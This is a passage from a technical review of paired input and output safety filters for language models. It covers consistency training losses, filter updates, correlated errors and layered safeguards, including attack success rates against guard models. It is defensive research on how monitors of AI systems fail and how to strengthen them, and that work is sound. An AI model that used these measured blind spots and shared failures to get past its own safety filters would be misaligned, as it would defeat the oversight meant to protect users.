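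A second rule marks a response as safe whenever the guard detects a refusal. Zaratiana and colleagues write that their rules let the extra tasks increase recall without reducing it. But this rule can reduce recall, because some responses open with a refusal and then give harmful help. Their comparison of the rules covers harm categories and jailbreaks, but not refusals.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one guard to judge an image, a user's request about the image, or the response to that request. A separate system prompt specifies which one to judge. The guard uses the same weights and the same five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", for all three. The first stage of training rewards it for writing the correct level and harm category for the specified target, and the second teaches it that the levels are ordered.

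The levels for both requests and responses come from the verdicts of three other guards. All three agreed at the lowest and highest levels, and they disagreed to varying degrees at the middle levels. When Wang and colleagues checked the levels against two labelled datasets, the share of unsafe examples rose with each level for both requests and responses. This supports the order of the levels, but it doesn't show that the fourth level means the same chance of harm for a request as for a response. An operator would need to know that before using one threshold for both.

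People also compared 1,000 pairs of examples from different levels. They judged the higher-level example riskier in 71% of pairs, the lower-level one riskier in about 11%, and the two equally risky in 18%. These figures measure the quality of the scale. The main reported result for the guard itself is again accuracy, with an F1 about 4% higher than the best earlier guard's.

### Teaching one judgement across several formats

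In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) come closer to rewarding consistency. They took 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets and presented each in several forms, which they call views. A case might appear as a user's prompt, a model's response, a longer conversation, or a record of one or more AI agents using tools. They used the resulting 8,482 examples to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

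Their loss has three parts. The first rewards the correct label for each view, as usual. The second, called a contrastive loss, rewards the guard for representing two views similarly if they come from the same case and have the same label. For a view $i$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the guard's representation of view $i$, $P(i)$ is the set of other views with the same case and label, and the sum over $a$ covers all the views compared with it. The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from distant ones. The loss is small when $z_i$ is much closer to the views in $P(i)$ than to the rest.

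The condition about labels makes this safe to use on exchanges. A harmful prompt and the refusal it received may belong to the same case, but they have different labels, so the loss pushes their representations apart. If the model had answered with harmful instructions, both labels would be "unsafe" and the loss would pull the representations together.

The third part adjusts the guard's confidence. It compares the guard's confidence on one view with the probability the guard gives to the correct label on the matching views, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

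Pham and colleagues tested the guard on three benchmarks with formats or policies it hadn't trained on. Its average F1 was 68.7, up from 23.6 before their fine-tuning. Without the contrastive loss, it was 48.2, about 20 points lower. When they left the confidence term out of both versions, the difference was only about 13 points (calculated from their published scores), so the contrastive loss helped more when combined with the confidence term.

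The method improved results on agent records and written policies, but not on checking prompts and responses, the two jobs of an ordinary pair of filters. The starting model already did both jobs well, and average F1 across eight standard tests of them fell by 0.35 points with the method.

The researchers did measure one kind of consistency, in the guard's internal representations. For each view, they found the closest representation among views in other formats and checked whether it came from the same case. It did for 39.5% of views, compared with 27.1% without the contrastive loss and 2.7% before fine-tuning. The guard had therefore learned to recognise a case in a different format, but it could still give two views with similar representations different verdicts if they fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

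### When a verdict should change and when it shouldn't

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct tests of consistency. Its guard, JudiAct, assigns one of four actions to requests and answers that may involve images: allow, warn, review (ask for more information) or refuse. One model handles both requests and answers, but as separate tasks. A safe refusal to a harmful request gets "allow", even though the request itself may get "refuse".

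The researchers built pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as the image, the request or the rules. People first judged each case on its own, then checked whether the verdict should change between the two. In one example, a photo shows a frayed lifting sling. A user who wants to lift something with it needs a warning, but one who wants to show it unloaded in a lesson doesn't. In other pairs, only the order of the rules changes, so the verdict should stay the same.

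Annotators agreed on about 90% of these checks (kappa 0.80) and on 86% of the actions themselves (kappa 0.76). The figures aren't fully comparable because the checks were yes-or-no questions and the actions had four options. Still, people can evidently judge whether a verdict should change about as reliably as they can judge the verdict itself, so such pairs are a practical source of training data.

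To learn from the pairs, JudiAct uses a loss called conditional matching. It takes a group of related cases and compares the correct assignment of labels with every other way of distributing the same labels among them. With two cases, of which only the first should get a flag, there is only one wrong way to do it. The loss then simplifies to

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}\right)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits for flagging each case. If the guard gives both cases a score of 0.9, the logits are equal and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the first 0.9 and the second 0.2, the loss falls to 0.03. Adding the same amount to both logits changes nothing, so this loss ignores how strict the guard is overall and rewards only the difference between the cases.

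If both cases should get the same label, there is only one way to distribute the labels, so the conditional matching loss is always zero. Conditional matching therefore teaches the guard when to change its verdict but not when to keep it, which JudiAct has to learn from the ordinary loss on each case.

JudiAct seems to have learned this fairly well. When only the order or numbering of the rules changed, it chose the correct action for both cases in 88.9% of pairs (with each group of related pairs counting equally). This figure comes from a small sample, since the whole test set has only 291 pairs that change the context in any way.

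Changing its verdict correctly was harder for JudiAct. He et al. also paired each of two images with each of two requests to make sets of four cases. JudiAct correctly judged the combined risk of image and request in all four cases in 32.5% of 120 sets, compared with 0.8% for the same model before guard training. That's a big improvement, but JudiAct still misjudged at least one case in about two thirds of the sets.

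Adding conditional matching raised F1, averaged over the four actions, only from 74.0 to 75.2 on requests and from 70.1 to 70.7 on answers, so most of the improvement must have come from the ordinary training on well-chosen cases.

JudiAct also scored lower than WildGuard on WildGuardTest, a standard text benchmark. Its F1 was 82.4 against 88.7 for prompts, and 72.0 against 75.4 for responses. Training for consistency may not be the reason for the lower scores, because JudiAct also comes from a 4-billion-parameter model for images and text and has a different set of actions.

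### A loss that penalises only contradictions

Suppose a developer wants one guard with a loss for prompts, a loss for responses and a third term for consistency. The simplest choice would be to penalise the squared difference between the prompt score $s_p$ and the response score $s_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \lambda\,(s_p - s_r)^2$$

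$\lambda$ controls how much the third term counts. This formula is an example of what not to do. In the Wi-Fi exchange with a refusal, the correct scores are 1 for the prompt and 0 for the response, which gives the largest possible penalty. With cross-entropy for the first two terms and $\lambda = 1$, the loss for this exchange is lowest at scores of 0.81 and 0.19. With $\lambda = 5$, it is lowest at 0.59 and 0.41. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would then miss the harmful prompt, even though the guard had minimized its training loss.

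About half of the exchanges in Mishra and colleagues' seven-model corpus paired a malicious prompt with a safe response, and the naive term would penalise correct verdicts on all of them.

A better term applies only to judgements that should have the same result:

| Two verdicts from the guard | Should the loss make them match? |
|---|---|
| A prompt before the response exists, and the same prompt afterwards | Yes |
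| A response under the same rules in a different order | Yes |
| A question with and without harmless documents | Yes |
| "Safe" and a named harm category for the same text | They conflict, so one has to change |
| A harmful prompt and its safe response | No |
| A harmless prompt and its harmful response | No |
| Two different responses to one prompt | Only if both have the same label |

Pham and colleagues tried a term of this kind as an alternative to their contrastive loss. Adapted to a guard with two jobs, it gives the following loss (the combination is an illustration, not a tested design):

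$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \lambda \sum_{g} \sum_{v \in g} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\bar{p}_g \,\|\, p_v\right)$$

Each group $g$ contains versions of one judgement that should all get the same verdict. The guard's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" for version $v$ are $p_v$. Training treats their average over the group, $\bar{p}_g$, as a fixed target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal.

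Suppose the guard scores the Wi-Fi prompt at 0.9 on its own but at 0.5 once the refusal is attached. Both scores are for the same prompt, so they belong in the same group. Their average is 0.7, and the penalty is 0.24 before multiplying by $\lambda$. The guard's score for the refusal isn't in that group, so it can stay near zero without any penalty.

The term doesn't penalize the guard for being consistently wrong. If the guard wrongly scores the prompt at 0.1 both times, the penalty is zero, so the ordinary prompt loss has to correct the mistake. A large $\lambda$ could also make the guard slow to learn from a version of the text that gives it better evidence.

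When Pham and colleagues used their version of the term, which directly rewards matching verdicts, the average F1 on the three new benchmarks was 68.4, compared with 68.7 with the contrastive loss. The term therefore barely lowers F1 in their setting, but someone would still need to count how many contradictions it removes.

Building the groups takes more care than writing the formula. The prompt-before-and-after group needs no new labels, because the prompt is the same text both times. But a developer who adds documents has to check that they are harmless, and one who rewrites a response has to check that the new version is no more harmful than the original.

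The term also can't fix a response verdict that depends too much on the prompt, as in the earlier test with empty responses. Fixing that requires examples like WildGuard's, in which the same prompt has a safe response and a harmful one.

### Giving both filters the same policy at run time

An operator can supply the policy with each text instead of training a fixed policy into the guard. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard that works this way. It takes an instruction, a yes-or-no question about the content, and the content itself, which can be a prompt, a response or both. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) also takes the operator's policy at run time.

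The main advantage is that an operator can change the rules for both filters at once, without retraining either. The operator still has to give each filter a different question. For the Wi-Fi exchange, the input question might be whether the user wants help getting into someone else's network, and the output question whether the response provides that help. The same distinction appears in one of Shieldstral's training examples, where a user asks how to make a weapon at home, the assistant declines, and the correct answer to "Does this response promote physical violence?" is no.

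Shieldstral's developers trained it on about 54 million examples. Many pair the same text with several questions, so the guard has to read the question as well as detect harmful text. In a test with the same aim, one text describes physical harm and another describes a kidnapping. If asked about deliberate physical harm, the guard should answer "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. It scored an F1 of 91.3 on the developers' own set of such questions.

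The developers also randomly varied the wording of instructions and questions, and the labels that mark who wrote what. This should make the guard's verdicts more consistent across templates, although the loss never directly compares two versions of the same example.

The training may have taught the guard to judge prompts more strictly than responses. The instruction tells the guard how strict to be, and the developers chose the strictness for each dataset. For example, they paired jailbreak data with strict instructions, and data on response quality and dialogue with lenient ones. An operator who wants one standard can use the same strictness in the instructions for both jobs, then check whether the guard applies it equally.

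Strong benchmark scores don't guarantee that a guard will follow a new policy. In tests by He and colleagues, Shieldstral had an F1 of 88.8 on WildGuardTest prompts and 79.8 on responses, both higher than WildGuard's. Yet Shieldstral flagged about a third of ordinary posts when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's rules.

A guard that follows policies well may also fail when the format changes. Pham and colleagues tested PolicyGuard, a guard trained to find policy violations in agents' actions. Its F1 was 87.6 on a benchmark for that task, but 7.1 on another benchmark of agent records that came without a policy for each case.

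### Updating one filter without disturbing the other

Even two filters that work well together can start to disagree when an operator updates one of them. Suppose a new output filter has an error rate of 4%, down from 5%. It might correct a fifth of the old mistakes and make no new ones, which would change 1% of verdicts. Or it might correct all the old mistakes and make entirely new ones, which would change 9%. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, 4% of all exchanges go from a right verdict to a wrong one. The update creates a new disagreement on any of those exchanges that the input filter judges correctly.

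UniGuard's average F1 on standard tests fell by only 0.35 points, but that doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed. The number could well be large, since Gomez and colleagues found that even retraining with a new random seed changes some verdicts.

In a joint guard, new training data for one job can affect the other, which makes the guard's verdicts harder to control. Adding prompts without responses to WildGuard's training data seems to have improved its judgement of responses. An operator who retrains a joint guard to fix false alarms on prompts could also make its response verdicts worse.

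One way to prevent this with a design like LeanGuard's is to freeze the shared encoder and retrain only the response head. The prompt verdicts then can't change, because nothing that produces them has changed. But the new head has to work with the information the encoder already extracts, which limits how much it can improve. Separate guards allow a full update of one filter while the other stays the same, but they require running two models.

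Researchers who work on image classifiers have a method for limiting new mistakes, called positive-congruent training. One version adds a term that keeps the new model close to the old one, especially on examples the old model got right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{update}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \mu \sum_{i} (\alpha + \beta c_i)\, D\left(p_i^{\text{old}}, p_i^{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ measures the distance between the two models' outputs on example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The settings $\mu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly training pulls the new model's outputs toward the old one's. If $\alpha$ is zero, the added term doesn't train the new model to copy the old one's mistakes.

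This method comes from a different setting and would need testing on a pair of safety filters. It protects the old filter's correct verdicts, so the two filters should mostly still agree where both were right. But it works only while the policy stays fixed. If the operator changes the rules, some correct verdicts become wrong, and the developer has to relabel the examples before deciding which verdicts to protect.

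Whatever the training method, an operator can run the old and new versions of a filter on the same labelled exchanges and count the verdicts that went from right to wrong. Checking the other filter's verdicts on those exchanges shows how many of the new mistakes it would still catch.

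## When does agreement between filters make a system weaker?

Agreement between filters makes a system weaker when both miss the same harmful exchanges. A second filter adds protection only when it catches harmful exchanges that the first one misses, so two good filters can still work poorly together.

### What shared mistakes cost

The two filters in the first section's example each had 90% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors. Suppose now that the output filter misses half of the harmful exchanges that the input filter misses, instead of a tenth, while its own recall stays at 90%. Suppose also that half of the filters' false alarms fall on the same exchanges. The results for 100,000 exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, are:

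| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges that only one filter flags | 180 | 100 |
| Harmful exchanges that both filters miss | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges that only one filter flags | 1,960 | 990 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked if either filter flags | 1,970 | 1,485 |
| Kappa over all exchanges | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Disagreement on harmful exchanges falls from 18% to 10%, but recall under the "either flags" rule also falls, from 99% to 95%, so five times as many harmful exchanges get through. An operator who tracked only kappa would see a large improvement and miss the drop in recall.

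If each filter misses a share $m$ of the harmful exchanges, and the two disagree on a share $d$ of them, their combined recall is

$$R = 1 - m + \frac{d}{2}$$

If each filter's recall stays fixed, combined recall therefore falls by one point for every two points of disagreement lost on harmful exchanges. On harmless exchanges, disagreement adds false alarms. A designer wants the filters to miss different harmful exchanges but pass the same harmless ones, and can't tell from a single agreement figure whether they do.

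Agreement can also rise because the filters have improved. If both reached 95% recall with independent errors, they would disagree on 9.5% of harmful exchanges and together catch 99.75% of them. An operator can distinguish improvement from shared errors by measuring what share of one filter's misses the other catches. That share is 95% for the improved pair and 50% for the pair with shared errors.

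### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority result. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote for a simplified anti-missile system.

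In a million random tests, 23 of the 27 programs each gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had never discussed the task made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Similarly, if developers fix the errors that public benchmarks reveal, their filters could be left sharing the ones the benchmarks don't cover.

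Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. The main result held up when *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. These shared errors reduced the benefit of redundancy, but a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

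Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected from random choices. In a larger group of 349 models, pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

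Those results don't transfer directly to filters. Two filters that are both wrong about an exchange must give the same wrong verdict, because there are only two verdicts. The important measure is how often they are wrong together, and studies of language models used as judges measure this more directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would predict fewer than one. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three models were unanimous.

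Choosing filters from different model families should help somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. If each filter misses a share $m$ of harmful exchanges and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, they both miss

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If each filter has 90% recall, the pair would have a combined recall of 94.2% with an error correlation of 0.53 and 95.9% with a correlation of 0.34, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. These figures are only illustrative because the correlations come from a task unrelated to safety. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors among judges.

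### Why two filters might make the same mistakes

Two guards fine-tuned from one base model start with the same gaps in knowledge. If the base model reads a language poorly, both guards may miss harmful text in that language. Guards from different companies can share gaps as well, because their base models learned from much of the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as reasons why the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. (Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.)

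Training two guards on labels from the same teacher model can weaken the pair considerably, even if everything else about them differs. Suppose the teacher wrongly labels as safe a kind of content that makes up 4% of harmful exchanges, and both guards learn to miss all of it. If each also misses another 6% of harmful exchanges independently, each has 90% recall, but together they catch only about 95.6%. Nearly all of their joint misses come from the teacher's mistake. Goel and colleagues found that a model gains more from another model's labels when the two make different mistakes. That is a reason to choose a teacher unlike the guard, but it doesn't prevent two guards with the same teacher from inheriting the same mistakes.

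Training a single guard for both jobs may add to the problem, because the input and output checks then share parameters as well as labels. A filter can also share weaknesses with the main model. If both are built on the same base model, a prompt that misleads one may mislead the other. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that a guardrail's value depends on its independence from the system it monitors.

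These causes are plausible, but none of the studies separates their effects in a pair of safety filters. The filters may also miss the same exchange simply because it is difficult to classify.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to separate the effect of the safeguards from the difficulty of the requests. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, an older open model that is easy to attack. One was a guard model that checked both prompts and responses. The others were two statistical checks on the prompt's text, two probes that read the main model's activations, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that tests several altered copies of each prompt. They then used automated attacks to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests past each safeguard.

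The researchers first ran the same attack several times with no safeguard. Different runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. None exceeded the no-safeguard average by more than 0.026, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation.

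The safeguards were not independent, in large part because some requests were easier to get answered than others. An operator who replaces one filter with a model from another family may therefore gain little if the main model answers certain requests too readily.

Pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, because the guard had cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3% and so had too few failures to correlate with anything. In a further test, two of the safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their results matched perfectly. Very low and very high correlations can both reflect how often the safeguards block, rather than whether they have the same weaknesses.

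The 3% figure for the guard also applied to only one kind of attack. A second kind got past the guard 19% of the time, with far less searching.

Unreliable grading limits the finer comparisons. Two language models that graded the same answers had a kappa between 0.33 and 0.59, depending on the run. Only one person, one of the two researchers, checked the grades, and that person agreed with the main grader on 79% of the answers it had graded consistently. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could hide real differences among the other six safeguards. When the researchers used the person's grades where available, no pair without the guard exceeded the no-safeguard correlation.

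The researchers also attacked several combinations as complete systems. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone. A combination of six safeguards, without the guard, let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The rate predicted from the separate tests was 47%, so an operator who relied on those tests would have overestimated the combination's protection.

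None of those pairs included the guard, which acted as a single safeguard for both input and output. The study therefore doesn't show how often an input guard and a separate output guard fail together. But Cunningham and colleagues' probe and external classifier stopped more attacks together than either did alone, so a well-chosen pair can add protection.

### Sending split verdicts to a stronger check

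When two filters have the same target, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Instead of blocking every such exchange, an operator can send it to a stronger model or a person. Suppose the system blocks exchanges that both filters flag and sends split verdicts to a check that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. With the same 100,000 exchanges as before:

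| | Harmful stopped | Harmless blocked | Sent to the stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, either filter blocks | 990 | 1,970 | – |
| Independent errors, split verdicts checked | 981 | 108 | 2,140 |
| Half of errors shared, either filter blocks | 950 | 1,485 | – |
| Half of errors shared, split verdicts checked | 945 | 545 | 1,090 |

When the filters make independent errors, the stronger check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through nine more harmful exchanges. It helps less when the filters share errors, because it never receives the 495 false alarms they then agree on (up from 10) or the 50 harmful exchanges they both miss.

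The example probably overstates how well the stronger check would perform, because exchanges on which two filters disagree are likely to be harder than average. The main model also has to answer every prompt first, as it does under the "both flag" rule. A service with ten million exchanges would produce about 214,000 split verdicts a day, and people could review only a small share of them.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) tests another way to find doubtful verdicts, which is to train separate models to estimate whether a security guardrail's verdict is correct. On datasets they weren't trained on, the best of these models were more accurate than trusting the guardrail for all three guardrails tested, though the gains were smaller for the stronger guardrails. But a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced accuracy for two of the three. Such an estimate could flag a verdict for review even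 when both filters agree.

Developers can also use split verdicts as new training cases. In the example with independent errors, each of the 2,140 split verdicts includes a mistake by one filter. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 46 exchanges that either filter got wrong. People can label the split cases, and developers can then add each one to the training data of the filter that got it wrong.

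This doesn't correct shared blind spots. With half of the errors shared, only about one in 2,000 of the exchanges that both filters pass is harmful, so random sampling is an inefficient way to find them. Deliberate attacks on the whole system are a better source. If one strong model labels all the new cases for both filters, both may learn its mistakes, which would make their errors more alike.

### Disputed cases and costly mistakes

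An operator who can't review everything has to choose between reviewing cases people dispute and cases where an automatic decision is likely to cause harm. Yadav found that these are often different cases. The study used 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. A cheap commercial model estimated the probability that each comment was toxic and answered further yes-or-no questions, including six about particular kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats.

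The model's confidence in its main answer was no better than guessing at identifying the quarter of comments on which raters were most divided (AUROC 0.46). The model's average uncertainty over the six narrower questions was much better (AUROC 0.75).

The ranking reversed when Yadav used the same signals to reduce the penalty for mistakes. Choosing comments for review by low confidence gave a penalty score of 0.504 (lower is better), while choosing them with the narrower questions gave 0.542, about the same as random choice at 0.546.

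Disputed comments weren't the best ones to review because of the penalties assigned to errors and reviews. Leaving up a toxic comment had a penalty of 5 units, removing a harmless one had a penalty of 1, and a review had a penalty of 0.5. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as for a review, so a review saves nothing. If one in six raters calls it toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected penalty of about 0.83, so a review saves 0.33.

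The model's confidence worked well for choosing which comments to review partly by accident. Because the model was overconfident, only about 24% of raters called a comment toxic when the model scored it near 0.5, which is close to the one in six (17%) where review is most useful. After Yadav corrected the scores, reviewing the comments nearest to 50% was slightly worse than choosing at random. On a second dataset, about hate speech, the narrower questions also lost their advantage in finding disputed comments, with an AUROC of 0.52.

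The study compared disagreement among people with a model's likely errors, and it didn't test pairs of filters. But the same reasoning about costs applies to split verdicts. An operator with a calibrated probability $p$ that an exchange is harmful can review the cases with the highest value of

$$\min\bigl(C_m\,p,\; C_b\,(1-p)\bigr)$$

where $C_m$ and $C_b$ are again the costs of a miss and of a needless block. This is the expected cost of the better automatic decision. Cases that divide people for other reasons, such as satire or reclaimed slurs, may need a decision about the policy, which a stronger classifier can't make.

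### Contradictions that add no protection

The case for separate filters doesn't justify every disagreement between them. A user whose question passes one day and triggers a block the next can't tell what to change, and a developer who sees conflicting verdicts in the logs has to investigate each one. If most conflicts turn out harmless, reviewers may start to ignore them.

Many conflicts arise because the filters detect different things. Mishra and colleagues' corpus had about 22,220 exchanges with malicious prompts, of which about 1,490 drew harmful responses. Suppose a perfect detector of malicious prompts runs before an output filter with 90% recall. The detector would stop the roughly 149 harmful responses that the output filter would miss, but it would also block about 20,730 safe ones, or about 139 for every extra harmful response stopped. Some of those safe responses were refusals,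 so users would lose little if they were blocked. For milder harms, though, most of the blocks made by the detector alone would add no protection.

Adding safeguards can also block more harmless requests than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When the safeguards ran separately, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once, but the full system refused 83. The extra 23 refusals came from interactions, because some safeguards changed the main model's instructions or the prompt itself. An ordinary input filter that only blocks or passes text wouldn't have that effect, but it could still add its own false alarms.

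An operator can remove many needless contradictions without making the filters miss the same things. Both filters can follow one written policy, with a stated target for each category of harm, and each can receive text in the format it was trained on. They can still use different base models, labels from different teachers, or different evidence. For example, one filter can use the text and the other the main model's activations.
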